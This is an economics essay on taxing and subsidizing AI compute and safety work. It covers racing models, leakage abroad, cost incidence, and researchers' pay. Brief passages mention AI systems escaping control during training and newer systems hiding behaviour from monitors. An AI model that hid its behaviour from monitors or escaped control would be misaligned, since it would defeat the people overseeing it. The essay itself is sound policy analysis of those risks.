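Jensen and colleagues model developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. If a developer puts *X*ₚ of compute into performance and *X*ₛ into safety, it gets

performance = *B* × *X*ₚ^β

safety = *A* × *X*ₛ^α ÷ performance^θ

*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to more compute. θ measures how much harder it is to make a better-performing system safe. Safety is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a safety of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one.

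A developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of total performance. The winner gets a prize, but a disaster destroys the prize and also harms every developer. A developer that puts more compute into safety therefore protects its rivals too, whereas putting more into performance lowers their chance of winning.

Suppose that α and β are both 0.5, and cheaper compute leads a developer to use four times as much for both performance and safety. Its performance doubles. The extra safety compute would also double its safety if performance stayed the same. If θ is 1, the better performance exactly cancels that gain. If θ is 0.5, safety rises from 9 to 12.7. If θ is 2, it falls to 4.5, and the chance that this developer causes a disaster rises from 10 to 18 percent.

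When developers are identical, more expensive compute therefore makes AI safer only if θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 here. Below that, a tax on all compute makes AI less safe, because the loss of safety compute matters more than the drop in performance. Jensen and colleagues checked this result numerically in many cases but did not prove it in general. They also cite an experiment in which chatbots became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew, but this is weak evidence about θ for a system that might escape human control.

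### Charging for one use of compute

A government could avoid this uncertainty by changing the price of only one use of compute. The table gives solutions to the same equations for an invented case with two identical developers, either of which can cause a disaster. In a disaster, each developer loses half the value of the prize. α and β are 0.5, and the chance of a disaster starts at 19 percent in every row.

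| θ | All compute costs twice as much | Performance compute costs twice as much | Safety compute costs half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21.0% | 17.2% | 15.5% |
| 1 | 19.0% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| 2 | 17.8% | 16.5% | 17.8% |

The tax on performance compute and the subsidy for safety compute both lower the risk in every row, so a government could use either without knowing θ. But it would have to tell the two kinds of compute apart, so relabelling performance compute as safety compute would be a problem for both policies.

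A tax on expected harm would require the government to measure the risk instead of making that distinction. If a disaster would also cause other people harm worth twice the prize, making each developer pay in advance for the harm it risked would lower the chance of a disaster to between 8 and 13 percent, depending on θ.

### A compute subsidy large enough to end the race

Jensen and colleagues also find that a government can make a disaster as unlikely as it wants by giving one developer cheap enough compute. Its rivals can no longer compete, so the developer doesn't have to put everything into performance and can spend heavily on safety. The government subsidizes compute rather than safety, and never checks what the developer does with the chips. It relies on the developer's wish to keep the prize and avoid losses from a disaster.

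A smaller subsidy can make things worse. The developer uses some of its cheap compute to improve performance, which makes its system harder to keep safe if θ is high. Its rivals may then cut their own safety work to keep up. In one set of cases, one developer is twice as productive as the other and the subsidy halves the price of compute. When θ is high, the safest choice is to subsidize neither. When θ is more moderate, subsidizing the more productive developer is best, because a clear leader feels less pressure to cut safety work.

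Subsidizing the more careful developer doesn't always reduce risk. Suppose one developer is more careful because it expects to lose twice as much in a disaster as its rival expects to. Subsidizing the careful developer can lead the less careful one to cut corners to catch up. Subsidizing the less careful one may sometimes be safer, because it no longer needs to rush and the careful one won't give up much safety to chase it.

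The result about a very large subsidy also depends on the prize being a fixed size. Jensen and colleagues note that it may not hold if developers value faster progress for its own sake, even when they have no rivals left. A real government that paid such a subsidy would be choosing a monopolist and giving it the chips to build whatever it liked, so the government would probably want to attach safety conditions. It would then need the same measures of safety effort that any other subsidy requires.

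### Slowing careless rivals or helping careful ones

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares punishments for unsafe developers with rewards for safe ones. In its model, two developers race for a large prize. Developing safely is slower and costs more, but developing unsafely may cause a disaster that wipes out the unsafe developer's gains. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy does better.

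Suppose unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development. If the risk of disaster is below a third, two unsafe developers do better on average than two safe ones, because their extra speed more than makes up for the chance of losing everything. But an unsafe developer also beats a safe one to the whole prize, so unsafe development spreads at any risk below 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, developers race even though they would all be better off if everyone were safe.

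In this model the incentives come from rival developers, not from a government. A safe developer can punish an unsafe one by slowing it down, perhaps by reporting it or refusing to work with it. It can also reward another safe developer by sharing staff or knowledge, which speeds that developer up. Either action slows the developer that takes it. In the range where racing hurts everyone, punishment usually reduces unsafe development more than reward does, and it can work even if it slows the punisher as much as its target. At its strongest, punishment stops both developers completely.

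Rewards work only if they speed up the recipient more than they slow the giver. If the giver loses 1.5 units of speed and the recipient gains 3, developers who give rewards have the advantage over unsafe ones once the risk exceeds 44 percent, rather than 78 percent. Few developers keep giving rewards, though, because a safe developer does better by accepting them and giving none.

Punishment can also cause what Han and colleagues call over-regulation. When the risk is below a third, an efficient punishment still suppresses unsafe development, even though the developers would gain from the extra speed. Rewards don't cause this problem. The researchers conclude that rewards are safer when the size of the risk is unknown, and that punishment may be better when the risk is clearly high.

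This argument against a risk tax is weaker than it seems, because the model's punishment is the same size whatever the risk, while a tax on expected harm would be small when the risk was small. The model also counts only the developers' losses. If a disaster did further harm to other people equal to nine times the prize, unsafe development would be worthwhile only below a risk of about 3 percent, not 33 percent, and much of what the model treats as over-regulation would be sensible.

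### More companies, or more resources for each

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the industry puts more of it into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

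Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI safer depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, firms spend enough of the extra resources on safety to make AGI safer. Above it, the extra resources make AGI more dangerous, and firms race even though they expect to lose from reaching AGI. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had raced, so it "may as well participate" (UChicago Harris, 2026).

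A tax on compute could therefore backfire in an industry with only a few developers, although it would still delay AGI. It would do more good in an industry with many. In Jensen and colleagues' model, the effect depends instead on how hard it is to make better systems safe. A government would need to know about both conditions before it could be confident that more expensive compute would help. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

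### What a risk tax does to the incentive to race

Companies can keep racing even when a catastrophe would be terrible for all of them. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, summarizes a 2025 model by Tan that shows why. In an invented example based on that model, a system would be worth $25 billion if it worked safely, and the first company to build it would pay $10 billion. The leader would get three-quarters of the value and the follower a quarter. There would also be a 10 percent chance of a disaster that cost each company $100 billion and left the system worth nothing.

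The leader expects to lose about $3.1 billion and the follower $4.4 billion, so if each company is sure that the other will go ahead, both try to be first. Doubling the cost of a disaster would not change this, because each company's expected loss would rise by the same $10 billion. A $2 billion tax on the company that releases the system would raise the leader's expected loss to about $5.1 billion, more than the follower's, so each company would rather let the other go first.

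Gan models three labs as they progress from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard over this period by about 0.083 (a small hazard is nearly the same as a probability). Gan divides this incentive to race into three parts: 0.075 comes from the contest for commercial leadership, 0.005 from ignoring the danger to the other labs, and 0.0025 from preferring profits sooner.

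| What each lab takes into account | Compute used for capability research | Chance of catastrophe | Compute used for research if racing carries a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own losses and the contest | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| All the labs' losses and the contest | 3.1% | 33% | 3.1% |
| Its own losses, with no contest | 0.33% | 12% | 5.2% |
| All the labs' losses, with no contest | 0.06% | 6% | 0.72% |

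The labs finish in 18 months when they race and in 69 months under the common rule in the last row. The chances of catastrophe come from an illustrative scenario. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research and sets the strength of the contest to match, so the contest's large role is partly a result of that assumption.

A tax covering the other labs' losses would move the industry from the first row to the second. It directly removes less than a tenth of the hurdle, but research falls so far because the tax also stops each lab from giving the contest three times as much weight as the danger it adds. The labs would still compete, since being first still wins customers.

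A tax on the harm to everyone would go much further. If people outside the industry stood to lose ten times as much as the labs combined, making each lab pay for all of that harm would divide its remaining hurdle by eleven, enough to slow the lab to the pace of the common rule. For catastrophes that kill everyone, the outside harm would be far larger. At $10 million a life, the lives of all Americans are worth 340 times the labs' combined stakes, if those stakes are $10 trillion. A correctly set tax would then far outweigh the pressure to race without removing it, and the labs would still go somewhat faster than a planner who counted the same harm.

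Paying for safety has a weaker effect on speed. If every lab spent 25 percent of its compute on safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. Because each month saved would then be less dangerous, the labs would raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety spending would cut the risk to about 4 percent. Faster racing also cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain from more productive safety research in the cases Gan reports. The research share would be 11 percent with two labs and 95 percent with four, so a subsidy that attracted another serious competitor could do a lot of damage.

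One lab slowing down alone reduces the risk less than a rule that applies to all of them. If one of the three labs slows to the pace that rule would set, the other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk is still 57 percent. A tax on a single developer would be limited in the same way.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about restraint without a government. In their model, two firms can watch each other and change speed at any time, while safety knowledge improves steadily. The firms race when the danger of getting ahead of that knowledge is low, pace themselves when it is high, and may do either in between. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing is easier to sustain if firms count losses to society, as a risk tax would make them do.

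Faster progress in safety also favors pacing in this model, which supports subsidizing safety research. But firms may still race even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as they can. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because one firm can build a large lead before its rival responds. So a government could help by requiring firms to disclose their internal systems, whether or not it also taxed the firms.

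### A race in the laboratory

These models assume that developers respond to risk in a calculated way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. Participants played in pairs, and in each round they chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player one step forward, while an unsafe one moved the player 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

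Every unsafe choice raised a participant's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Raising that maximum is a little like raising a risk tax, since the person who takes the risk bears more of the consequences. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

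The researchers looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Participants were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so. If a participant was level in the race and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent raised their odds of playing unsafe by about 80 percent. People who were ahead tended to play more safely and those who were behind less safely, but this pattern was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Participants whose first move was unsafe also tended to play unsafe more often later.

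The researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them. Every group also faced the same competition, so the study can't show how much unsafe play the competition caused. And the setback was uncertain and came at the end, while a tax would be certain and charged in advance, so a company might take it more seriously. Still, the results give reason to doubt that developers in a close race would respond smoothly to a higher price on risk. If a tax allowed one competitor to keep taking risks, the others could follow.

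### How a tax leaks

Leakage is the movement of a taxed activity to people or places that the tax doesn't reach. If each unit of AI development that a tax prevents at home causes ℓ units elsewhere, the harm it avoids is

harm per unit at home − ℓ × harm per unit elsewhere

In the earlier flat-tax example, each unit did harm of 8. Suppose untaxed foreign developers replace 30 percent of the units the tax prevents, and each replacement does harm of 12 because these developers are less careful. Each unit prevented then avoids only 4.4 of harm (8 minus 30 percent of 12), and the best flat rate falls from 8 to 4.4, leaving aside the foreign developers' own gains. If they replace more than two-thirds of the units, the tax increases total harm.

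Companies can move training abroad. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI telling a British consultation on copyright that companies make "strategic decisions on where to train models". OpenAI had an interest in saying so, but a large tax would give it a reason to leave. If moving a training run cost $5 billion, a developer would do it to avoid the $34 billion tax from the earlier example, but not to avoid a $50 million tax. The tax rates that best match the harm are therefore also the most likely to drive training abroad.

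A company can avoid a tax on domestic data centres without moving its staff or its chips, by renting chips in another country and running the training over the internet. A tax on domestic companies would cover that training but miss foreign developers that rent chips in the taxing country. To cover both, a government could tax its own developers wherever they train and tax domestic cloud providers on foreign customers' training runs, with a credit so that nobody pays twice. A developer could still move its headquarters, though this would be slower and more visible than renting chips abroad.

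Free models can also escape the tax, because there may be no sale to tax. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) describes how DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Baidu release their strongest models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. A US government commission has interpreted this as a deliberate attempt to undercut American companies that charge for access. A government could still tax cloud companies that run the models for customers, but not someone who runs one on a private computer.

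Switching to an open model can itself be dangerous, because a developer can't monitor what people do with a model they have downloaded. Suppose 100 high-risk users of a monitored service each do $1 million of expected harm. A tax on use, such as a token tax, raises the price, so 20 stop using AI and 30 switch to an open model, where each does $3 million of expected harm. With the other 50 unchanged, total expected harm rises from $100 million to $140 million. A tax on dangerous training runs raises prices less directly, since the developer has already paid it by the time it sells access.

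Price competition also leaves less profit to tax. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, competition from open models and a British digital levy both reduce foreign companies' hold on the market, but only the levy raises money. A corrective tax on compute doesn't depend directly on profits, but a developer with a thin margin would be more likely to leave and would have less of its own money to spend on safety.

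### The competitiveness objection

Many opponents of AI regulation argue that it would help China. ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026) claims that leading Western firms divert engineers and money to compliance while state-backed Chinese firms face no comparable burden at home. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* adds that the lower cost of Chinese models will help them enter developing economies. A tax that raised the price of American models would give Chinese models a further advantage there.

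*Mutually Assured Deregulation* disputes the premise that safety oversight slows developers unacceptably, and says it is largely a myth that China is a "wild west". Lawfare also rejects the claim that regulating at home amounts to unilateral disarmament, but concedes that heavy-handed rules can entrench incumbents and stall a fast-moving field.

Both sides are mostly arguing about rules rather than taxes. A rule that requires a few more tests costs a developer little compared with its training budget, but a tax equal to the full expected harm could cost more than the developer expects to earn. If so, the objection is weak against a modest tax or a testing requirement and strong against a full risk tax that only one country charges. The objection's strength also depends on the danger. If a foreign rival's system would be just as likely to escape control, driving development abroad protects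 nobody, though delay at home still helps somewhat if it gives researchers time to find safety methods that the rival would use.

### Charging foreign systems at the border

A government could charge foreign developers the same tax when they sell to its residents. This would stop them from undercutting taxed companies in the home market. It would work best for paid access to models on foreign servers, where there is a seller and a customer. Because the tax is charged at the point of sale, it would apply wherever the company keeps its servers.

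A border charge can't cost a foreign developer more than the taxing country's market is worth to it. Suppose a developer earns $6 billion a year in that market and faces a $34 billion charge. It would leave, but could still train the system and sell it elsewhere. People in the taxing country would be safer from misuse of the service the developer had sold there, but not from a system that escaped during training. A border charge is therefore much better at protecting taxed companies from competition than at protecting people from a catastrophe that begins abroad.

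The government would also need evidence about a system it couldn't inspect. It could set a high default rate and offer a lower one to foreign developers that let auditors in. But Lancieri, in *AI regulation*, warns that countries and companies can use AI rules to protect their own interests. A default rate that fell mostly on foreign companies would look like a tariff, and other countries might respond with charges of their own.

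### Agreements on a common tax

An agreement between the countries with frontier developers would address the cause of leakage. Each country could charge the same rate and keep the revenue, so joining would cost it less than paying into a common fund. A shared rate would also weaken the argument that someone else will build the system anyway.

Governments could cheat without changing the tax rate. Suppose a country collects $3 billion in tax on large training runs, then gives its developers $3 billion in subsidies for electricity and chips. If the subsidies rise with the amount of training, they cancel the tax. Inspectors would have to examine subsidies as well as tax returns. Han and colleagues point out that treaties on climate, timber and fisheries have been hard to enforce because the parties are sovereign.

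Countries would also need to agree on how to measure the danger. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* describes some common ground. A framework from the Shanghai AI Lab and the organization Concordia requires tests for extreme dangers before release, as do some approaches elsewhere. The Emirati company G42 increases scrutiny as systems cross capability thresholds, and the European Union places extra duties on developers of the most capable models. A common tax would require countries to test for the same dangers, but agreeing on those tests would still leave them far from agreeing on a price for each danger.

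Kapelko proposes a fee that wouldn't need a government. An independent matchmaker would help labs find useful ways to share compute, data or research, and charge them for the extra danger their faster progress created. The fees would fund safety research. Labs would join because finding partners and writing contracts on their own would cost more.

But that saving also limits the fee. Two labs that could work together directly for an extra $50 million would not pay a matchmaker $34 billion for the danger they added, even if that figure were accurate. The matchmaker could charge a small fee, but its service might then speed up the race by more than the fee could offset. Kapelko also warns that the plan fails if too much of the research it funds improves AI capabilities.

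### Subsidies across borders

A safety subsidy gives a developer no reason to move abroad and may encourage it to stay. It can also reduce the risk from developers that no domestic tax could reach. The shared research project in the earlier example prevented harm of 60 across three developers. If two foreign developers of the same size also used the published method, the total would rise to 100. The country that paid for the project would share in that benefit, since a catastrophe abroad could also harm its own people.

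Developers abroad will adopt only the safety tools that benefit them. A free tool that finds faults customers notice would probably spread quickly, but a monitor that adds 20 percent to compute costs and protects only the public might not spread at all. An untaxed developer in a race would have no reason to run it. Research that makes safety cheaper is therefore more useful across borders than a subsidy for routine oversight at home.

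Foreign competition can also make it less worrying that a subsidy encourages extra development. In the original worked example, each unit that a subsidized developer built did harm of 4. If that unit displaced 0.3 of a foreign unit that did harm of 12, total harm would rise by only 0.4. But this assumes that a foreign rival cuts back when the subsidized developer expands. In a race, the rival may speed up instead, and the extra unit would then increase the harm from both developers.

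Governments can compete with subsidies as well. If two countries offer ever larger credits to attract the same lab, the lab may choose the more generous country and do no more safety work than it had already planned. Grants for published research avoid most of this problem, because a country benefits from the results wherever the researchers work.

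## Who ends up paying the alignment tax?

A developer that has to pay for oversight, or pay a tax on its risk, can pass some of the cost on to customers through higher prices. Customers may pay most of it if they can't switch to another model, but they pay little if switching is easy. A subsidy moves the cost to taxpayers, and some of the money may go to higher pay for the few people who know how to do safety work. Customers can also get less compute for the same price if the developer uses more of it for safety research.

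### How a cost splits between buyers and sellers

Economists call the final division of a cost its incidence. In a competitive market, incidence doesn't depend on who sends the payment to the government. If a tax of $1 per unit raises the price by 30 cents, buyers bear 30 cents and sellers bear 70, whichever of them fills in the tax return. The price settles where buyers cut their purchases by as much as sellers cut their sales. For a small tax, this gives

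buyers' share = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

The demand elasticity is the percentage fall in purchases when the price rises by 1 percent. The supply elasticity is the percentage fall in sales when sellers receive 1 percent less. The side with the higher elasticity bears less of the cost because it can more easily cut back on buying or selling.

Suppose a tax adds $1 to the cost of serving a million tokens, and the supply elasticity is 2. If customers can easily switch to similar untaxed models, their demand elasticity might be 8. The price then rises by 20 cents and developers lose the other 80. If customers have built their software around the taxed models and would struggle to switch, their demand elasticity might be 0.5. The price then rises by 80 cents. A subsidy of $1 splits in the same proportions, so locked-in customers would gain 80 cents from lower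 prices, while developers of easily replaced models would keep 80 cents.

Real customers seem to be somewhere in between. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. When a company hosting an open model raised its price by 1 percent, it sold about 1.1 percent fewer tokens. With a supply elasticity of 2, customers would bear 64 percent of a tax. Total demand responds less to price, because customers can't avoid a general price rise by switching hosts. A tax that covered every model would therefore fall more heavily on customers than one that left out cheap alternatives.

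Other evidence on switching is mixed. Among firms that used several models on Microsoft's cloud, Demirer and colleagues found that most still did more than 90 percent of their work with one. Open models cost about 90 percent less than comparable closed ones, but had only a quarter of OpenRouter's traffic in December 2025. But none of that month's ten most popular models had existed in February, which suggests that customers do switch when a better model comes out, even if they may not switch to save money.

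In the short run, developers are less able than customers to cut back. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, while Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers can leave at any time. A developer in this position saves little by selling less. If the supply elasticity is 0.25 and the demand elasticity is 1, customers bear only 20 cents of a $1 tax. Years later, when the developer can choose how many chips to order, the supply elasticity might be 4, and customers would bear 80 cents. A tax on tokens alone is an exception to the short-run result, because the developer could quickly move chips from customers to its own research.

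### When a developer can set its own price

The rule assumes no seller is large enough to set the market price. A monopolist may pass on more or less of the cost, depending on how demand changes as the price rises. Suppose each unit costs a monopolist the same amount to supply. If demand falls by the same number of units for each $1 added to the price, the monopolist passes on 50 cents of a $1 tax. If demand falls by 3 percent for each 1 percent added to the price, the most profitable price is always 1.5 times the cost, so a $1 tax raises the price by $1.50. The monopolist still loses profit, because it sells less. Competing firms with the same costs would pass on exactly $1.

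A large developer can also charge some customers more than others. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* describes a model in which a cheap open rival enters the market. Users who value AI least switch to the rival, those who value it most stay, and the original seller does best by cutting prices for those in between. A developer facing a new safety cost would probably recover most of it from customers who need its best model.

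Closed models usually keep their launch price for as long as they are on sale, so a new cost might not affect prices until the next model comes out. For now, OpenAI's owners bear the cost of the monitoring described earlier, because the company isn't billing customers for it.

Fixed costs, such as a tax on a training run or the cost of a research project, don't make it more expensive to serve one more customer. A developer that already charges the most profitable price has no reason to change it, so its owners pay. Customers lose only if the cost leads developers to build fewer models or leave the market.

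The owners who pay are those who hold shares when investors learn of the tax. If investors expect it to reduce profits by $1 billion every year and they want a 10 percent return, the company's value falls by $10 billion at once. Anyone who buys shares afterwards pays a lower price, so the tax doesn't leave them worse off.

### Who pays under each policy

Suppose a developer sells 100 million units a year, and each unit does $3 of expected harm to other people. Oversight costs $1 per unit and reduces the harm to $1. Customers bear 60 percent of any change in the developer's costs, shareholders 30 percent, and staff 10 percent through lower pay. For simplicity, sales don't change. The table shows each group's loss in millions of dollars, with gains as negative numbers.

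| Policy | Customers | Shareholders | Staff | Taxpayers | People exposed to the risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so no oversight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Oversight required by law, with no public money | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Tax equal to the harm | 120 | 60 | 20 | −100 | 100 | 200 |
| Subsidy of $1 per unit, the cost of oversight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
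| Subsidy of $2 per unit, the value of the harm prevented | −60 | −30 | −10 | 200 | 100 | 200 |

With no policy, nobody pays for oversight, and the people exposed to the risk bear the whole loss. The other four policies all prevent the same harm. Under the tax, the developer and its customers pay for both the oversight and the remaining harm. Under the larger subsidy, they profit from oversight at taxpayers' expense. Each dollar of subsidy may also cost society more than a dollar because of the taxes that fund it, which would raise the totals in the last two rows.

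A government could pay the $100 million of tax revenue to the people still at risk. Faivre and Cen suggest paying revenue from AI taxes to residents near data centres and workers who lose their jobs. The government would have to compensate people for the risk of a catastrophe before one happened, perhaps with an annual dividend. People in other countries would bear the same risk but would probably receive nothing.

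The table also assumes that the price of oversight stays at $1 no matter how much developers buy, which is doubtful when both compute and people are scarce.

### Taking compute from customers or from research

Anthropic has told investors that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply. A developer in this position has to take chips from other uses to run more safety research. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* compares taking them from customers with taking them from capability research.

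The model follows one developer from when AI automates coding to when it outperforms top experts at everything. At full speed this takes 18 months, with 50 percent of compute going to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Customers lose service now if compute for safety comes from their share, and better models later if it comes from capability research. Gan asks which source reduces danger more for each unit of service customers lose.

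Who bears the alignment tax depends on how much customers gain when the developer finishes and no longer needs compute for capability research. If all the freed chips can serve customers, their share of compute rises from 45 to 95 percent, so each month of delay sacrifices a large gain. If chips built for training can't serve customers, their share stays at 45 percent and delay sacrifices much less.

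Gan assumes that the value of the service rises with the square root of compute, so quadrupling the compute doubles the value. Suppose a developer has already moved some compute from customers to safety, leaving 35.2 percent for customers and 14.8 percent for safety. Taking another percentage point for safety from research removes 25 percent more danger than taking it from customers, because safety knowledge has longer to build up. But taking it from research also delays the finish by about three days.

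| Customers' share of compute after finishing | Increase in the value of their service from finishing | Danger removed per unit of lost service, taking from customers | Danger removed per unit of lost service, taking from research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 13% | 0.084 | 0.111 |
| 63.5% | 34% | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| 95% | 64% | 0.084 | 0.062 |

Taking compute from research therefore does less harm than taking it from customers if customers would end up with less than 63.5 percent of compute, and more harm if they would end up with more. The threshold depends on the size of the sacrifice. The table assumes that customers can lose up to 11.5 percent of the service they would otherwise get during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. If they could lose 34.5 percent, taking compute from research would do less harm whatever happened afterwards, because customers would have so little left that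 each further cut would hurt them a lot.

### How much the extra safety compute achieves

With the 11.5 percent limit, taking a constant share of compute from customers lowers the modelled probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Doing most of the safety research early lowers it to 51 percent, because early knowledge gives protection for longer and customers lose less when models are still weak. Safety research then starts with more than a third of all compute and falls back to 5 percent halfway through the rise in capability. If the starting probability is 25 percent, doing most of the research early lowers it to 14 percent.

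These are conditional scenarios, not forecasts. The 75 percent figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the productivity of safety research by assuming that a one-year pause at the start would cut that figure to 40 percent. If safety research were only a tenth as productive, customers would be the cheaper source in both the 45 and 95 percent cases.

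The answer also depends on the choice of a square root. If the value of extra compute to customers falls off faster than that, they lose more when compute is taken from them, and it should come from research instead. Gan notes that the OpenRouter estimate of demand elasticity, just above 1, implies a much faster falloff. That estimate measures switching between hosts over short periods. The whole market responds less, which would strengthen the case for taking compute from research, but customers may respond more over several years, which would weaken it.

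Anthropic's accounts also point towards research as the source of compute. Serving paying customers took at most 38 percent of its compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 73 percent in that half-year, covered research and model development, free users and the company's own use. In Gan's model, once capability research takes more than 64 percent of compute, a developer loses less by taking compute from research, whatever customers can use afterwards, because a cut of one percentage point then slows research less. But the 73 percent includes free users and some safety work, so the share for capability research could be below 64 percent. Estimates of OpenAI's research share are about three-quarters for 2024 and about half for 2025.

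Gan's model has no prices, so it can't show who bears the financial cost. If a government made every developer take compute from customers, the developers might even profit. With a market demand elasticity of 0.5, for example, selling 10 percent less would raise the price by about 23 percent and developers' revenue by 11 percent, so customers would pay more in total for less service. A developer that did this alone would lose customers to its rivals. Taking the compute from research would instead reduce what shareholders can expect from future models.

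### Subsidies and researchers' pay

A subsidy can also raise the price of the work it pays for. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) examined US government research spending. A significant part of any increase in funding goes into higher pay, because most research money pays salaries and the number of scientists and engineers changes slowly. The effect was strongest in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Mining, civil and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, saw no such increase, according to the article *rerouting the pork barrel*.

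Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well research policy works may be 30 to 50 percent too high. At that rate, a programme that seemed to produce $100 million of extra research would have produced between $67 million and $77 million. Companies with no government money had to pay the higher salaries too, so they did less research.

The finding concerns direct government funding, not tax credits, but the same problem can arise whenever public money increases demand for people with scarce skills. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, argued that the United States had subsidized companies' demand for scientists and engineers without ensuring that universities would train more of them. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, studied Congress's doubling of the medical research budget between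 1998 and 2003. The budget then stopped growing, and younger researchers in particular had trouble winning grants. More encouragingly, the UK tax relief described earlier raised patents as well as spending, so higher pay can't explain the whole increase in spending.

Frontier safety researchers are probably scarcer than physicists were. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, each earning $400,000, and the government offers employers a 25 percent credit on researchers' pay. If the demand elasticity is 1, total spending on researchers rises by a third, as in the earlier table of tax credits. The amount of extra work that money buys depends on the supply of researchers.

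| Supply elasticity | Rise in price | Rise in amount of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (experienced researchers, this year) | 26% | 6% |
| 2 (researchers, after several years of training) | 10% | 21% |
| 10 (AI-assisted checking, with plenty of chips) | 3% | 30% |

In the first row, the government spends $133 million and gets about 59 more researchers, or $2.25 million for each. The rest of the money goes to people who do useful work, and higher pay may draw others into the field. If the new recruits come from capability research, the subsidy also slows that research a little. But a non-profit that gets no credit and has a $10 million payroll could employ only 20 researchers at the higher pay, instead of 25. A subsidy meant to improve safety inside AI companies could therefore reduce the number of outsiders able to check them.

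Fellowships and training grants directly increase the supply of safety researchers, but take years to work. A government that wants results sooner could increase the subsidy gradually, giving the field time to grow, and extend it to universities and non-profits so that they don't lose staff to subsidized companies.

### When AI does more of the oversight

AI-assisted oversight can grow much faster than the number of trained people. Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026). If AI can take on a similar share of safety research, less of a subsidy will go to researchers' pay. Computing costs for a given level of ability have also fallen sharply. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years.

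The price of adequate oversight won't necessarily fall as fast. A monitor that reliably checked last year's systems may miss what this year's can hide, so developers may need a new, expensive model to do the monitoring. If chips are scarce, a subsidy for monitoring compute could mostly raise chip prices, which would benefit chip makers and cloud companies instead of researchers.

Human reviewers may also become a bottleneck. Suppose an AI monitor screens a million actions a day and passes 1 percent of them to human reviewers. If each reviewer can handle 100 cases a day, the developer needs 100 reviewers. Monitoring ten times as many actions would require 1,000 reviewers unless the monitor became better at choosing which cases to pass on. A subsidy that covered only the AI would raise the pay of people who can judge the hard cases.

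### Who should pay?

People who agree about these effects can still disagree about what is fair. Many supporters of a risk tax believe that the polluter should pay. Faivre and Cen argue that the companies that cause AI's harms generally don't suffer from them, and that a tax can move some of the cost back to those companies. On this view, a developer that creates a danger has no more claim to public money for reducing it than a haulage firm has for fixing its brakes.

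The argument for public funding starts from the fact that safety knowledge is a public good. Econlib's *Research and Development* explains that people can use knowledge without paying whoever produced it. It seems unfair for one developer's shareholders to pay the whole cost of a discovery that protects everyone.

This explains why somebody besides the developer should contribute, but not why taxpayers should. The danger exists because companies are building powerful AI, and a levy on all of them could fund the same published research. The public-good argument is also much weaker for routine monitoring, from which other developers learn little.

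A company taxed on the principle that the polluter should pay may pass the tax on to its customers. In the locked-in example, customers pay 80 cents of every dollar of tax. Supporters of the tax can reply that customers benefit from the product and should pay its full cost, including the risk. That is reasonable for a company that uses AI to write advertisements, but harder to accept for a public hospital that relies on one model, especially as taxpayers would then pay through the hospital's budget.

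Much of the disagreement is about what people are entitled to. If everyone has a right not to be put at risk without their consent, a subsidy makes them pay for something that was already theirs. But if developers are entitled to build anything the law allows, a new tax takes something from them. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 in a million risk of death is worth $10 to each American. Someone might gladly pay that $10 and still think the company responsible should have paid it.

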